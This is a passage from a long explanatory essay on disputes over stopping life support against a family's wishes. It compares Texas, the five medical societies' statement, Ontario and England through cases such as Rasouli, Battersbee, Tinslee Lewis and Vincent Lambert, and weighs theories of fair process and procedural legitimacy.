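7. The doctors carry out the result, and if it goes against Ruth they may stop the ventilator but should provide good palliative care.

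Step 6 is the most important addition to the Texas process because it lets an outside body overrule the committee, whereas in Texas Ruth could ask a court only for more time. If the committee or the appeals body sides with her, the doctors should continue treatment or transfer her father to someone who will. The second opinion also helps with the factual part of the dispute, because a doctor who has not been arguing with Ruth for three weeks may see Mr Doyle's chances differently. But the statement is only professional guidance, so it cannot create an appeals body where none exists, and it gives doctors no legal immunity.

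Some disputes are too urgent for all seven steps. Suppose Mr Doyle's heart begins to fail one night, and Ruth asks for ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body and can take over from the heart. He would die before a committee could meet. Under the statement, the doctors may refuse if they are highly certain that the treatment is outside accepted practice. They should first look for a stopgap to keep him alive through the full process. If there isn't one, they should check that the other clinicians agree and get as much review as time allows. The American Thoracic Society also suggests questions for doctors to ask themselves, such as whether they would let an appeals board or court review their reasons in public, and whether they are sure that the patient's race, sex or ability to pay has not influenced them.

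This shorter process depends on a substantive standard, a rule about which treatments doctors may refuse or stop. The committee exists because people disagree about values, but in an emergency the doctors apply their own view of "accepted practice", and the committee may only hear about the decision later.

The ethics committee of the Society of Critical Care Medicine, one of the five societies, wanted to make the standard clearer. In 2016 Kon, Shepard and colleagues, in *Defining Futile and Potentially Inappropriate Interventions*, proposed that intensive care is generally inappropriate when there is no reasonable expectation that the patient will survive outside an acute hospital, or when there is no reasonable expectation that the patient's brain will recover enough to perceive the benefits of treatment. They say doctors who want to stop on these grounds should still complete all seven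 steps, except in emergencies, and they accept that some hospitals will never overrule a family.

Kon and colleagues supported the definition with surveys in which most people said they would not want life support in such a state, but the size of the majority varied a lot. In one study, 94% of patients with chronic lung disease would refuse a ventilator if they were in a permanent coma, but only 58% of homeless people would. They also left out research from Asia and the Middle East, partly because people there tend to have different standards of futility. This makes the agreement look broader than it is, since families with those standards also have relatives in American intensive care units. The definition also does not settle Mr Doyle's case, because Ruth and the doctors could still disagree about whether a 2% chance is a "reasonable expectation".

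### Decisions outside the hospital

Ontario and England both give the final decision in a contested case to people who do not work for the hospital, but their rules about consent differ. Pope, citing the legal scholar Hilary Young, says that in general doctors in the United Kingdom may refuse to provide life-sustaining treatment without consent, while doctors in Ontario may not.

Ontario's rule comes from the case of Hassan Rasouli, who suffered severe brain damage from an infection after surgery in Toronto in 2010. His doctors believed he would never regain consciousness and wanted to remove his ventilator, but his wife refused. The doctors argued that they did not need her consent to stop something with no medical benefit. In *Cuthbertson v. Rasouli* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada disagreed by five votes to two. It held that withdrawing life support counts as treatment under Ontario's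 Health Care Consent Act, so doctors need the surrogate's consent. If they think the surrogate is refusing for the wrong reasons, they can apply to the Consent and Capacity Board, an independent tribunal that includes lawyers, doctors and members of the public.

The Board examines how the surrogate decided. The surrogate must follow any wish that the patient expressed while capable and that applies to the circumstances. If there is none, the surrogate must act in the patient's best interests, which include the patient's values and beliefs as well as the likely medical effects. If the Board finds that the surrogate has not followed these rules, it can direct the surrogate to consent.

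In Ontario, the hearing would depend on Ruth's two memories of her father. The doctors could argue that his remark about the nursing home was a wish that applies to him now. Ruth could reply that it was a passing comment, and that his churchgoing is better evidence of what he valued. The doctors' belief that the ventilator is pointless would not be enough to win. They might also lose because they acted too soon. Pope describes a 2010 case in which the Board turned a doctor down because he needed to do more before he could conclude that the surrogate had not complied.

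The Board must begin a hearing within seven days of an application, unless the parties agree to a delay, and decide within a day after the hearing ends. Either side can then appeal to the Superior Court of Justice, which can take much longer.

In England, Ruth would have less power from the start. A relative has no general right to decide for an adult who lacks capacity, though doctors must consider the views of people close to the patient. *Conflict before the courtroom* explains that the patient's own choice comes first if he made a valid advance refusal of treatment or appointed someone to decide for him. Otherwise the decision depends on his best interests under the Mental Capacity Act 2005. In a case brought by Leslie Burke, the courts established that the right to refuse treatment does not include a right to demand it.

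When a dispute cannot be resolved, the hospital can ask a judge to decide whether continuing treatment is in the patient's best interests. For adults, the case goes to the Court of Protection. The judge considers the patient's past wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, so Ruth's memories of what her father wanted would be evidence there too, but she would have no power of her own to withhold consent. The judge can also reject the doctors' view of his interests, although English courts do not order unwilling doctors to provide treatment.

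The case of Archie Battersbee, a 12-year-old boy from Essex, went through nearly every level of the English system. His mother found him unconscious at home in April 2022. Doctors thought his brain stem was probably dead, but his parents wanted him kept on the ventilator. A High Court judge ruled in June that he had died. The Court of Appeal set that ruling aside and sent the case back for a decision on his best interests. In July a second judge, Anthony Hayden, decided that treatment could no longer benefit Archie and was only drawing out his death. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision, and the Supreme Court and the European Court of Human Rights declined to intervene. Doctors withdrew the ventilator on 6 August.

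Archie was a child, so the law that applied to him differs from the law that would apply to Mr Doyle, but judges look to the patient's best interests under both. His parents had several chances to persuade someone outside the hospital, and one of them changed the question the court had to decide. Meanwhile, the hospital kept treating him for four months, whereas a family under the Texas rules of 1999 could have had less than two weeks.

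| Process | Who decides | By what standard | How fast | With what appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 1999 | Hospital committee | The committee's own view of what is inappropriate | At least 48 hours' notice, then ten days | None on the decision itself, and a court can only extend the ten days |
| Five societies, 2015 | Hospital committee | Competing ethical considerations, with no fixed test | No set deadline, and a shorter process in emergencies | Independent appeals body |
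| Ontario | Consent and Capacity Board | The patient's known wishes, or else best interests | Hearing within seven days, decision within one more | Superior Court of Justice |
| England | Judge | The patient's best interests | Very quickly if urgent, but often weeks or months | Court of Appeal, with permission, and sometimes the Supreme Court |

None of these processes gives the woman with pneumonia a hearing. CEJA wanted hospitals to make rationing decisions openly and separately, and never to call them futility decisions. In Ontario and England the decision depends on Mr Doyle's wishes and interests, so her need for the bed is not a reason to stop his treatment. In Texas the committee members might well know that the unit was full, and the Act gave Ruth no way to find out whether that had influenced them.

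## What happened when hospitals used these procedures?

Until 2023, Texas did not require hospitals to report how often they used the committee process. The main early figures come from a survey of about 200 Texas hospitals, which covered 256 disputes between 1999 and 2004. Families agreed to stop treatment in 71 of them. Another 78 patients died before the ten-day wait was over, 30 moved to another facility, and the hospital stopped treatment for 33. In the other 45 cases, the hospital carried on even though its committee had ruled against treatment. (These outcomes add up to 257, so the survey may have counted one patient twice.)

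Hospitals used the power to stop treatment in only about one dispute in eight, and more often chose not to use it. Many patients in these disputes are so ill that they die within days even on a ventilator, and nobody then has to carry out the committee's decision.

Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston has a narrower policy, under which doctors may decline to offer resuscitation if they believe it would do more harm than good. *Experience with a hospital policy on not offering cardiopulmonary resuscitation when believed more harmful than beneficial* (Courtwright et al., 2015) reviews 134 disputes from 2007 to 2013. In 45 of them, the patient or surrogate agreed to forgo resuscitation after a first ethics consultation. In the other 89, the ethics committee recommended against offering it 67 times and in favour 22 times, so it did not always side with the doctors. Its recommendations were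 not significantly linked to the patient's age or race, though 89 cases are too few to rule out a moderate bias. About 90% of the patients who were not offered resuscitation died within 90 days.

Some of the patients counted in that last figure may have died because nobody tried to restart their hearts, so it may support the committee less than it seems to. Neither set of figures includes a comparison group of similar disputes handled without a committee, so the figures cannot show how many of the 71 Texas families would have agreed anyway, or how many gave in because they expected to lose. A high rate of agreement could result from intimidation as well as from a fair process.

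### Efficient but lopsided

Pope, a law professor, asks whether the Texas process is a fair way to give doctors the power to stop life support without consent. He judges it by the standards that American constitutional law sets for government hearings, and he takes no position on whether doctors should ever have that power.

Pope finds the original process lopsided by those standards, because hospital insiders can decide at short notice, without set criteria or an appeal. These faults also make each other worse. Without set criteria, more time would help Ruth less because she still would not know what she had to show, and an appeal judge would have no standard for checking the committee's decision. Pope thinks modest amendments could fix the process.

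Defenders of the Act point out that courts have problems too, and Pope agrees that litigation is slow, expensive and public, and that the patient often dies before a judge can rule. Chris Dunn's mother sued after a Houston hospital's committee ruled in 2015 against treating him further. The hospital kept treating him, and he died about a month after it could have stopped. In 2019 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of her case because there was no longer a live dispute. Defenders can also say that hospitals often do more than the law requires. One study found that they gave families an average of 7.9 days' notice, about four times the legal minimum.

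Another defence appeals to the consciences of doctors and nurses. The Texas Catholic Conference of Bishops (2020) called its position a balanced one that respects both patients and the "conscience of health care professionals". This is a reason to give staff some way out of treatment they think cruel, but a weaker reason to prefer this particular process, because an independent panel could also release them. A slower process would, however, prolong the strain on nurses who believe they are hurting a patient.

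### How much procedure is enough?

American courts usually decide how much procedure a person is owed with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about a man whose disability benefits the government had stopped. A court considers three things:

1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and how much additional safeguards would reduce the risk;
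3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

The test resembles a cost-benefit calculation, although the Supreme Court did not put it in numbers. A safeguard is worth adding when Δ*p* × *L* > *C*, where Δ*p* is how much the safeguard reduces the chance of a wrong decision, *L* is the loss from a wrong decision, and *C* is the burden of the safeguard. Suppose an independent second opinion costs $2,000 and prevents one wrongful withdrawal in every 200 cases. Preventing each wrongful withdrawal costs $400,000. Many people would consider that reasonable for a patient who could live for years, but fewer would for one who would die within days under any treatment.

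Eldridge lost, partly because the government could repay him if a later hearing went his way. Mr Doyle's doctors could not undo a withdrawal of treatment, so the private interest in his case is about as strong as it could be. The burden includes staff time, the cost of his care and the bed he occupies. If he can suffer, it also includes what he suffers during the wait.

The risk of error is harder to assess. Better procedure can catch ordinary errors. A second doctor might find that Mr Doyle's chance of waking is 10%, not 2%. A longer search might turn up his letter. An outside member might notice that the doctors were influenced by the unit being full. But the committee could have all the facts right and still decide that a 2% chance isn't worth pursuing. A court would need a standard for how small a chance is too small before it could call that decision a mistake, and the 1999 Act didn't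 set one.

The value disagreement also affects *L*. If unconscious life has no value for Mr Doyle, he loses only his small chance of waking when treatment is wrongly stopped. If it has the value Ruth thinks it has, he loses his remaining life whether or not he would have woken. The test gives strong reasons for safeguards against factual mistakes, but it cannot settle whether unconscious life has value for him.

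### Tinslee Lewis's case

Tinslee Lewis was born in February 2019 with a severe heart defect and underdeveloped lungs. Her heart filled 90% of her chest, about twice the normal share. Surgeons at Cook Children's Medical Center, a private hospital in Fort Worth, operated on her several times. After a crisis in July she needed a ventilator constantly, and doctors kept her deeply sedated because even a nappy change could make her oxygen level drop sharply.

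Her doctors came to believe that she was suffering and would never improve. Some nurses chose their shifts to avoid caring for her. Her mother, Trinity, did not accept that Tinslee was suffering in the way the staff described, and believed because of her religious faith that there was a solution the doctors had missed. Hospitals in Boston and Houston agreed with the doctors that further surgery would not help, and declined to take her.

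According to Justice Birdwell in *T.L. v. Cook Children's Medical Center*, the hospital told Trinity on Friday 25 October that its ethics committee would meet the following Wednesday. Staff had spent weeks urging her to let Tinslee die naturally, but before this notice nobody had told her that the committee would make the final decision. Nineteen of the 22 members who attended were hospital employees. The committee heard from the attending physician, Trinity and her father, deliberated in private for 30 to 45 minutes, and unanimously supported the doctors. It had no written standard of proof. Its chair testified that members weighed burdens against benefits and drew on their "combined wisdom".

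Trinity received the decision late the next evening. She had until 10 November to find another hospital, which left six business days. She sued on the last of the ten days. A trial judge refused to order the hospital to continue treatment, but an appeals court kept it going while it considered the case. In July 2020 the appeals court ruled for Trinity by two votes to one.

The judges first had to decide whether the constitutional right to due process applied at all, because it protects people against the state and Cook Children's is a private hospital. Birdwell reasoned that the Act had given the hospital two powers that traditionally belong only to the state: overruling a parent to protect a child, and deciding which ways of dying are lawful. On this reasoning, the hospital was acting for the state when it used those powers.

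Justice Gabriel (2020), dissenting in *T.L. v. Cook Children's Medical Center*, replied that the state may have an interest in a decision without being responsible for it. Gabriel relied on a 1982 case in which the Supreme Court held that private nursing homes were not acting for the state when they moved patients to lower levels of care, even though the state paid for and regulated that care. Texas wrote the committee's procedure but did not tell the committee what to conclude about Tinslee. The hospital made the same argument when it asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. This side seems stronger, since American courts more often find that private hospitals do not act for the state. But Gabriel expressed no opinion on whether the procedure was fair, so no judge on the panel defended it.

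Cook Children's Medical Center's *Brief of Appellee* (2020) did defend the process. The hospital argued that using it deprives no patient of life, because if Tinslee died after doctors removed the ventilator, her disease would be the cause. It also argued that the law cannot make doctors give treatment that violates their ethics. Birdwell answered that the ventilator was keeping her alive and that her doctors had started it willingly, with her mother's consent. He therefore treated stopping a treatment differently from refusing to start one, although the AMA's code considers that difference ethically irrelevant.

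### What the court found wrong

Birdwell thought the notice far too short, because Trinity had only two full business days and part of a third before the meeting. New patients in Dallas or Houston waited an average of twelve days to see a cardiologist, so Trinity had no realistic chance of getting a second opinion in time. The right to attend the meeting also gave her little power to challenge the doctors. The committee did not normally let families bring a medical expert, and the Act gave her no right to question anyone. The Texas Attorney General agreed with Trinity that the process lacked adequate notice, a meaningful hearing and an impartial decision-maker.

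Birdwell also compared Trinity's rights with those of people in similar situations. If the hospital had reported Trinity to the state for medical neglect over the same refusal, she would have had more legal protection. If a committee had proposed action against Tinslee's doctor over his professional conduct, the doctor could have had at least 30 days' notice of a hearing, a lawyer, and the right to cross-examine witnesses. It is hard to see why a doctor's professional standing should get more protection than a patient's life. The main difference is urgency, but Tinslee had already been in hospital for eight months when the committee met.

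He applied the *Mathews* test and found that each part favoured Trinity. The interests at stake were life and a parent's right to decide for her child. The risk of error was substantial because Trinity could not properly contest the doctor's opinion. The burden of better procedures was small in comparison.

He was less convincing about the standard. He objected that "medically inappropriate" let the committee decide however it liked, and pointed to courts elsewhere that ask whether stopping treatment is in a child's best interests and require "clear and convincing" evidence. That would make the committee explain its decision and require stronger evidence. But Trinity and the doctors already disagreed about Tinslee's best interests, and Birdwell himself noted that the Texas Supreme Court had twice found it impossible to weigh an impaired life against no life at all. A higher standard of proof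 would require a committee to be more certain, but wouldn't help it make that comparison.

The appeals court found only that Trinity would probably succeed, and ordered the hospital to continue treatment until a full trial. It did not decide whether the Act was unconstitutional in every case, although Cook Children's Medical Center (2020) wrote in its petition to the Supreme Court that the appeals court had "invalidated the Act". The Texas Supreme Court and the US Supreme Court both declined to review the decision, which left it standing without endorsing it.

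The case was still awaiting trial in 2021, when the hospital asked for a July date and the family asked for the following January, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. Doctors had testified that Tinslee had no chance of recovery and that each day was torture for her. She went home in April 2022, aged three. The Associated Press's *Texas girl at center of life support battle leaves hospital* (2022) attributes the news of her improvement to Texas Right to Life, the anti-abortion group that had campaigned for her. She still needed a portable ventilator, and her care had cost about $24 million.

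Her doctors had been wrong about how long she could live. The attending physician had testified in 2019 that she would probably not survive another six months even with treatment. The specialists in Boston and Houston had agreed that more surgery would not help her, so the failed search for a transfer had seemed to confirm the prognosis. A single case can't show how often doctors make this mistake. But if the hospital had stopped the ventilator in November 2019, she would have died and the prognosis would have looked correct. Her survival does not settle whether those years in intensive care were good for her, which was the other question in dispute.

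### The 2023 amendments

The ruling left hospitals unsure whether they could rely on the Act, and in 2023 legislators amended it through House Bill 3162, which took effect that September. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* describes hundreds of hours of negotiation between medical and patient groups. No one testified against the bill in committee, according to the House Research Organization's *Amending provisions related to life-sustaining care and DNR orders* (2023). In the Texas Hospital Association's *End-of-Life Care in Texas Hospitals*, Robert Fine, who had worked on the original Act, called the bill the first update in 20 years in which every advocacy group had a say.

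| | Under the earlier rules | Since September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the meeting | 48 hours | Seven days |
| Time to find a transfer | Ten days | 25 days |
| Family's role in the meeting | May attend | May also explain the request, respond to the doctors, and bring close relatives and up to four others, such as a lawyer or doctor |
| Medical records | At most the last 30 days | The whole hospital stay |
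| Standard | "Medically inappropriate", undefined | The same phrase, with five factors to consider |
| Committee | Excludes the attending physician | The same, but the family learns members' first names and titles |
| Appeal against the decision | None | None |
| Report to the state | None | Within 180 days of the notice |

If Ruth's hospital gave her notice on 1 March, the committee could meet on 8 March and the doctors could switch off the ventilator on 3 April. Under the old rules they could have done so on 14 March.

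Another change may help her more than the extra days. Some facilities refuse patients whose breathing tube still goes through the mouth, but will consider those who have had a tracheostomy, a surgical opening in the neck for the tube. When a facility turns a patient down, the hospital must now ask whether a tracheostomy or a surgical feeding tube would make the facility more likely to accept the patient. If it would, the doctors must perform the operation, provided that it is medically reasonable, the hospital can do it and the surrogate consents. The 25 days normally start only after the operation. The requirement removes one reason a search might fail even when a facility has no objection to treating the patient.

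The amendments also bring in a partial substantive standard. The committee must consider the patient's well-being, but it may not judge the patient's quality of life. Nor may it consider a disability that the patient had before coming to hospital, unless the disability bears on whether the treatment is medically appropriate. In deciding whether life support is inappropriate, the committee must consider whether the treatment:

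- will prolong the natural process of dying or hasten death;
- will cause substantial, lasting and objectively measurable pain that its benefits do not outweigh;
- will seriously worsen life-threatening problems without enough benefit to make up for it;
- is consistent with the prevailing standard of care;
- goes against wishes that the patient clearly documented.

The law does not say how to weigh these factors. It does say that considering them does not count as judging quality of life.

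Three of them are little help to Mr Doyle's doctors. He may feel no pain, the ventilator is not making his other problems worse, and he left no written wishes. The doctors would have to argue that the ventilator prolongs the natural process of dying or falls outside the standard of care. Ruth would answer that it is keeping her father alive, and they would be repeating their old argument in different words. The doctors' other reason for stopping, that he would need full-time nursing even if he woke, now looks like a forbidden judgement about quality of life.

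The ban could protect disabled patients from a committee that thinks their lives are worth less. It could also encourage members to hide their real reasons. If most of Ruth's committee thought that no one would want to live as her father does, they could write that the ventilator prolongs dying, and readers of the explanation would not learn the real reason for the decision.

Some of the court's other objections remain. The committee can still consist entirely of hospital staff and deliberates in private. Families may respond to the doctors but have no right to cross-examine them, and the law sets no standard of proof. Going to court for more time is also still awkward. Birdwell cites a Texas judge who explained in 2005 that a family's only quick option was a temporary restraining order. Because judges do not hear evidence before granting one, the judge said, the family could not present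 the proof of a likely transfer that an extension requires.

### Why do hospitals report so few cases?

The new reporting duty should have produced better figures than the early surveys. Hospitals must tell the state how long each step took, whether the committee met, whether the patient moved or died, and whether doctors stopped treatment. They must also report the patient's age group, sex, race and insurance status, which could help show whether the process mostly affects poor or minority families. The state publishes only totals. The individual reports are confidential, and regulators may not use them to discipline anyone, according to the statute as set out in FindLaw's *Reporting Requirements Regarding Ethics or Medical Committee Processes*.

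Texas Health and Human Services' *Medical Ethics Committee Reporting* (2025) states that the agency received no reports between 1 September 2023 and the end of that year. We can infer almost nothing from this about how often hospitals used the process, because hospitals have 180 days to report. Even one that gave notice on 1 September had until 28 February 2024.

In *Texas Advance Directives Act* (2026), a post on his blog, Pope writes that the state's later reports, including the one for April 2026, show almost no hospitals using the process. He thinks disputes are as common as ever and offers four possible explanations for the low use.

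The most hopeful explanation is that hospitals now resolve nearly all disputes informally, through better communication, mediation and time-limited trials. Pope says there is substantial evidence that 95% of conflicts can end this way. But if 100 Texas hospitals each had ten disputes a year, the remaining 5% would be about 50 disputes, and the figures show almost none. According to Pope's earlier article, such disputes made up 13% of ethics consultations at one large American cancer centre and 29% at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Informal resolution could explain the figures on its own only if it worked much more than 95% of the time, or if Texas had very few disputes.

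Pope's second explanation is that families give in because they know the hospital will eventually win. These cases would be almost impossible to tell apart from good mediation, because in both the family agrees, the committee never meets and the hospital has nothing to report. Researchers would have to ask families why they agreed. They could also compare Texas with states that have no such law. If Texas families agreed much more often after similar discussions, the threat of the process would be a likely reason.

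There is more evidence for Pope's third explanation, that doctors may be the ones giving in. In the early survey, hospitals continued treatment in 45 cases after their own committees had ruled against it. Since then, Tinslee's case has shown hospitals that using the process can lead to years of litigation and bad publicity. It also weakened their main incentive for using the process, because Birdwell held that following the Act does not protect a hospital from a federal civil rights claim. Karina Sanchez, then a law student, reached a similar view of the rules before the amendments in *The Texas Advance Directives Act* (2023). She argued that doctors need some legal way to stop treatment that only delays death, but that the Act's constitutional flaws had made it useless to them.

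Finally, hospitals may be using the process without reporting it. Outsiders cannot check this directly, because the individual reports are secret, but use seems to have been low even before hospitals had to report it. In 2020, 94 hospitals told the Texas Hospital Association that they had used the process a total of four times in two years. That is about one case a year for every 47 hospitals, compared with about one for every four in the survey from 1999 to 2004. The two surveys may not have counted the same things, and the hospitals chose what to tell their own trade association, but the drop is too large to dismiss. The association published its figures in the same month as the ruling in Tinslee's case, so neither that ruling nor the 2023 amendments can have caused the drop. Earlier lawsuits, such as the one over Chris Dunn, may have made hospitals more cautious.

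## When does a fair procedure make a contested decision legitimate?

Suppose a Texas hospital gives Ruth every safeguard in the 2023 law, and its committee still decides against her. She could ask why she should respect the decision, since it shows only that most of the committee's members think a 2% chance of waking is too small, not that they are right. Citizens can ask much the same about laws they voted against, and most of the philosophical work on the question is about their case.

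### What kind of procedure is a committee?

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls distinguished three kinds of procedural justice. In the perfect kind, there is a standard for the right result that is independent of the procedure, and the procedure is certain to meet it. Rawls's example is a cake that several people want to share equally. If the person who cuts the cake gets the last slice, they will cut equal slices to avoid being left with a small one.

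Imperfect procedural justice also has an independent standard, but no procedure is certain to meet it. A criminal trial should convict only the guilty, but even a careful trial sometimes convicts an innocent person.

Pure procedural justice has no independent standard for the right outcome. If people gamble on fair terms, nobody can say beforehand who ought to end up with the money, so any result is fair. But they must actually have placed the bets; a thief can't justify keeping your money by saying you might have lost it in a fair game.

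CEJA's comparison with a trial fits the factual part of a futility committee's work. The committee can be wrong about whether Mr Doyle would wake or about what he wanted, so that part is a case of imperfect procedural justice.

The committee's procedure is harder to classify when it decides whether a 2% chance is worth pursuing. Prince and colleagues describe an approach under which treatment is futile if the committee decides that it is. That would be pure procedural justice, and the committee could never be mistaken. But then a coin toss would do as well as a hearing, and few people would accept a coin toss as the way to decide whether Mr Doyle lives. Also, unlike gamblers, who agree to play, Ruth never agreed to let the committee decide.

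Rawls's less famous idea of quasi-pure procedural justice fits better. He thought that principles of justice rule out some laws but leave a range of acceptable ones, and that any law within the range is just if a legislature with proper authority enacted it. Applied to hospitals, this would mean that some decisions are wrong whoever makes them, such as stopping treatment for a patient who is recovering and wants to live. In other cases, both stopping and continuing are defensible, and a fair procedure may choose between them. Mr Doyle's case looks like one of these. But somebody still has to decide which options are defensible, and the idea does not explain why a committee, rather than Ruth, should choose between them.

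### Four conditions for a fair process

The best-known account of fair process in health care is accountability for reasonableness, which the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed for decisions about limited resources. *Accountability for reasonableness* (Daniels, 2000) describes how some countries first appointed national commissions to write principles for setting priorities. Critics found the principles too general to settle real disputes. People disagree, for example, about how much priority to give the worst off, but Daniels argues that they can still agree on a fair way to decide.

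Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, an update on the framework, set four conditions: publicity, relevance, revisability and enforcement.

Publicity means that people can find out the grounds for a decision. A letter telling Ruth that the committee "weighed the benefits and burdens" would not be enough, because she couldn't tell what would have changed the decision. The condition also covers people outside the family. If the hospital published its reasons with the names removed, the next family could check whether it had treated a 2% chance the same way before. Texas keeps its individual reports confidential, so families there can't make that comparison.

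Relevance means that a decision must rest on reasons that fair-minded people can agree bear on the matter. Daniels calls people fair-minded if they want to cooperate on terms they can justify to each other. Suppose Ruth says the ventilator must stay on because God forbids anyone to choose when a person dies. A doctor who does not believe in God has no reason to accept that as a rule for everybody, but can see why it matters if Ruth says that her father believed it. Doctors must also give relevant reasons. Ruth can recognise "he keeps getting infections" as a reason, but "I would hate to live like that" only expresses the doctor's own preference. The need of the woman waiting for a bed is also relevant, but only to a decision about who gets the bed.

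People can agree that a reason is relevant but disagree about how much it counts. Ruth may accept that the infections matter but think they matter less than the chance of waking. Badano (2017), in *If You’re a Rawlsian, How Come You’re So Close to Utilitarianism*, objects that the relevance condition admits so many considerations that decision-makers end up balancing them by intuition.

Revisability means that people can challenge a decision and that new evidence or arguments can change it. In Mr Doyle's case, any appeal has to come before the ventilator is withdrawn, and whoever hears it must be able to change the decision. The Texas court would not satisfy this condition because it may only extend the time for finding a transfer, but the independent appeals body in the five societies' statement might.

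Enforcement means that someone makes sure the hospital meets the other three conditions. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, which uses the framework to study a Ugandan hospital, allows this regulation to be voluntary or public. Voluntary regulation would not reassure Ruth much if the hospital that wants her father's bed also checked its own fairness.

A process could meet all four conditions and still lack authority. If Ruth's neighbours held a hearing about her father, published careful reasons and offered her an appeal, she could still ignore their decision, because nobody gave them the power to make it. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities* uses "legitimacy" for the moral authority of the decision-makers and "fairness" for the conditions of the process. Ruth has reason to respect a decision only if the decision-makers are legitimate and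 the process is fair.

Accountability for reasonableness also suits some parts of Ruth's dispute better than others. People who disagree about funding a drug share the aim of meeting a population's health needs fairly, and they need a common answer because the money can't go to everyone. The same is true of beds in intensive care, where *Accountability for reasonableness and criteria for admission, triage and discharge* applies the framework. But if another bed were free, it would be less obvious why Ruth and the doctors needed a common answer about what a 2% chance is worth.

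### Why should a dissenter accept the result?

On one view, a procedure binds the people who lose because ignoring the result would treat everyone else as less than equal. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends a version of this view in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). He starts from the fact that people often need to act together even though they disagree about what to do. A majority vote gives each person's opinion as much weight as possible while weighting everyone's equally. Losers who ignore the result give their own opinions more weight than everyone else's.

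Thomas Christiano, a political philosopher, adds in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that everyone's judgement is fallible and tends to favour the interests they know best. If doctors alone decide, families have reason to fear that even well-meaning doctors will overlook what matters to them. An equal say lets people see that others are treating them as equals.

Both arguments are about making laws in a democracy, and they support a hospital committee only indirectly. Ruth has no vote on the committee, but she could vote for the legislators who gave it its power, so she has some reason to respect the Texas law as law. That gives her little reason to think this committee has treated her as an equal, especially if all its members work for the hospital.

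David Estlund, also a political philosopher, gives a different explanation in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He thinks a procedure has authority if it tends to make better decisions than chance would, and if people with any reasonable point of view could accept that it does. It can then have authority even when a particular decision is wrong. If a properly run jury convicts a man whom the jailer believes to be innocent, the jailer should normally still lock him up, because juries tend to get things right and people can defend that claim to one another. Ruth might likewise have reason to respect a committee's wrong decision if the committee were generally good at avoiding them.

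Suppose the hospital settles the dispute with a coin toss. Estlund argues that if fairness were all that mattered, the toss would have as much authority as a vote or a hearing, and he uses this as an objection to theories that rely on fairness alone. Waldron can reply that respect requires people's opinions to count, and that a coin ignores them, so it could choose an option with one supporter over an option with ninety-nine. But if opinion were evenly divided, an equal-respect theory would have little objection to the coin, while Estlund would still prefer a hearing that was better than chance at finding the right decision. Both could accept a coin toss for the last bed if two patients had equally strong claims, because neither choice would be better than the other.

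Suppose the hospital appoints five neurologists who have been right about recovery in nine cases out of ten. On Estlund's account, there is good reason to trust them with the forecast, since Ruth could check their record. But they have no comparable record on whether a 2% chance is worth pursuing, and she can reasonably deny that they judge this better than she does. For Estlund, knowing more than other people does not by itself give anyone the right to rule them. Waldron and Christiano would object even if the neurologists did have unusually good judgement about values, because letting them decide alone would give Ruth no say on a matter where she is their equal.

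Adding experts helps only if each is more likely to be right than wrong. This follows from Condorcet's eighteenth-century theorem about majority votes. Suppose committee members judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right. A majority of five will be right about 68% of the time, and a majority of 21 about 83% of the time. If each member has only a 40% chance, those figures fall to 32% and 17%. *In Favour of Medical Dissensus* (Wilkinson, Truog and Savulescu, 2015) uses the theorem to argue that agreement among doctors does not show that they are right.

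Some evidence suggests that doctors can be wrong about a patient's wishes more than half the time. In one simulation, 27 doctors received medical information about an elderly man with cancer and could interview him and his wife. The couple had clear and stable preferences about intensive care, but fewer than half of the doctors treated him as he wished. The study was small and included only one scenario. If doctors were generally that unreliable about patients' wishes, though, a larger committee of doctors would be more likely to get them wrong than a smaller one. Real committee members also don't judge independently. They often have the same training and employer, so they may make the same mistakes, and a committee of 21 may be little more accurate than a committee of five.

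### Vincent Lambert and the case for dissensus

Using a procedure to choose between two reasonable options means overriding somebody. Dominic Wilkinson, a neonatologist and ethicist, and the philosopher Julian Savulescu argue that reasonable disagreement is often a reason not to override the patient or family. They call their approach "dissensus".

Wilkinson, Truog and Savulescu first applied the dissensus view to disagreements within a medical team. Some guidelines tell doctors to reach a consensus before limiting treatment, which can let one or two cautious doctors block what a patient would have wanted. Under the dissensus view, doctors may offer the family the choice to limit treatment if even one member of the team, after reflection and discussion, supports doing so and is prepared to take over the patient's care.

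Wilkinson and Savulescu (2018), in *Ethics, conflict and medical treatment for children*, extend the idea to families who want treatment to continue. They think doctors should not impose a decision to stop if another informed specialist has good reasons for continuing and would take over the child's care. They treat disagreement between professionals as evidence, though not proof, that more than one option is reasonable. The dissenting doctor must know the facts of the case, give clear reasons and be willing to change position if the evidence changes. The wider society must not have already considered and rejected those reasons.

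Suppose a neurologist at another hospital reads Mr Doyle's scans, examines him, says that a 2% chance justifies another month on the ventilator, and offers to take him as a patient. The dissensus view then favours Ruth. The neurologist's opinion would count for less if she had not looked at the scans or could not name any result that would change her mind. If no doctor anywhere would continue treatment, the dissensus view gives Ruth little protection.

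Wilkinson and Savulescu (2019), in *Current controversies and irresolvable disagreement*, apply the approach to Vincent Lambert, a French nurse who suffered a severe brain injury in a motorcycle accident in 2008. Doctors diagnosed a vegetative state, in which a patient may be awake but shows no awareness. His wife, Rachel, wanted doctors to stop feeding him through a tube, and his parents wanted them to continue. France's highest administrative court ruled in 2014 that stopping was lawful, and the European Court of Human Rights found in 2015 that it would not breach his right to life. Doctors stopped the feeding on 20 May 2019 but had to resume within 24 hours, after an appeal court ordered them to wait for a United Nations disability committee. A higher court overturned that order in June. Doctors stopped the feeding again on 2 July, and Lambert died on 11 July.

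The courts reached a final decision but did not produce agreement, and Wilkinson and Savulescu doubt that any amount of debate would have done so. In a survey published in 2014, 40% of the public supported withdrawing treatment from patients in a vegetative state, 18% opposed it and 40% were unsure. Wilkinson and Savulescu ask whose values should govern Lambert's life, rather than which side was right, and answer that his own should. In *Withdrawing life support only one persons view matters*, Wilkinson (2019) says more bluntly that the wishes of Lambert's parents, other doctors and the Pope were irrelevant if Lambert would not have wanted to stay alive.

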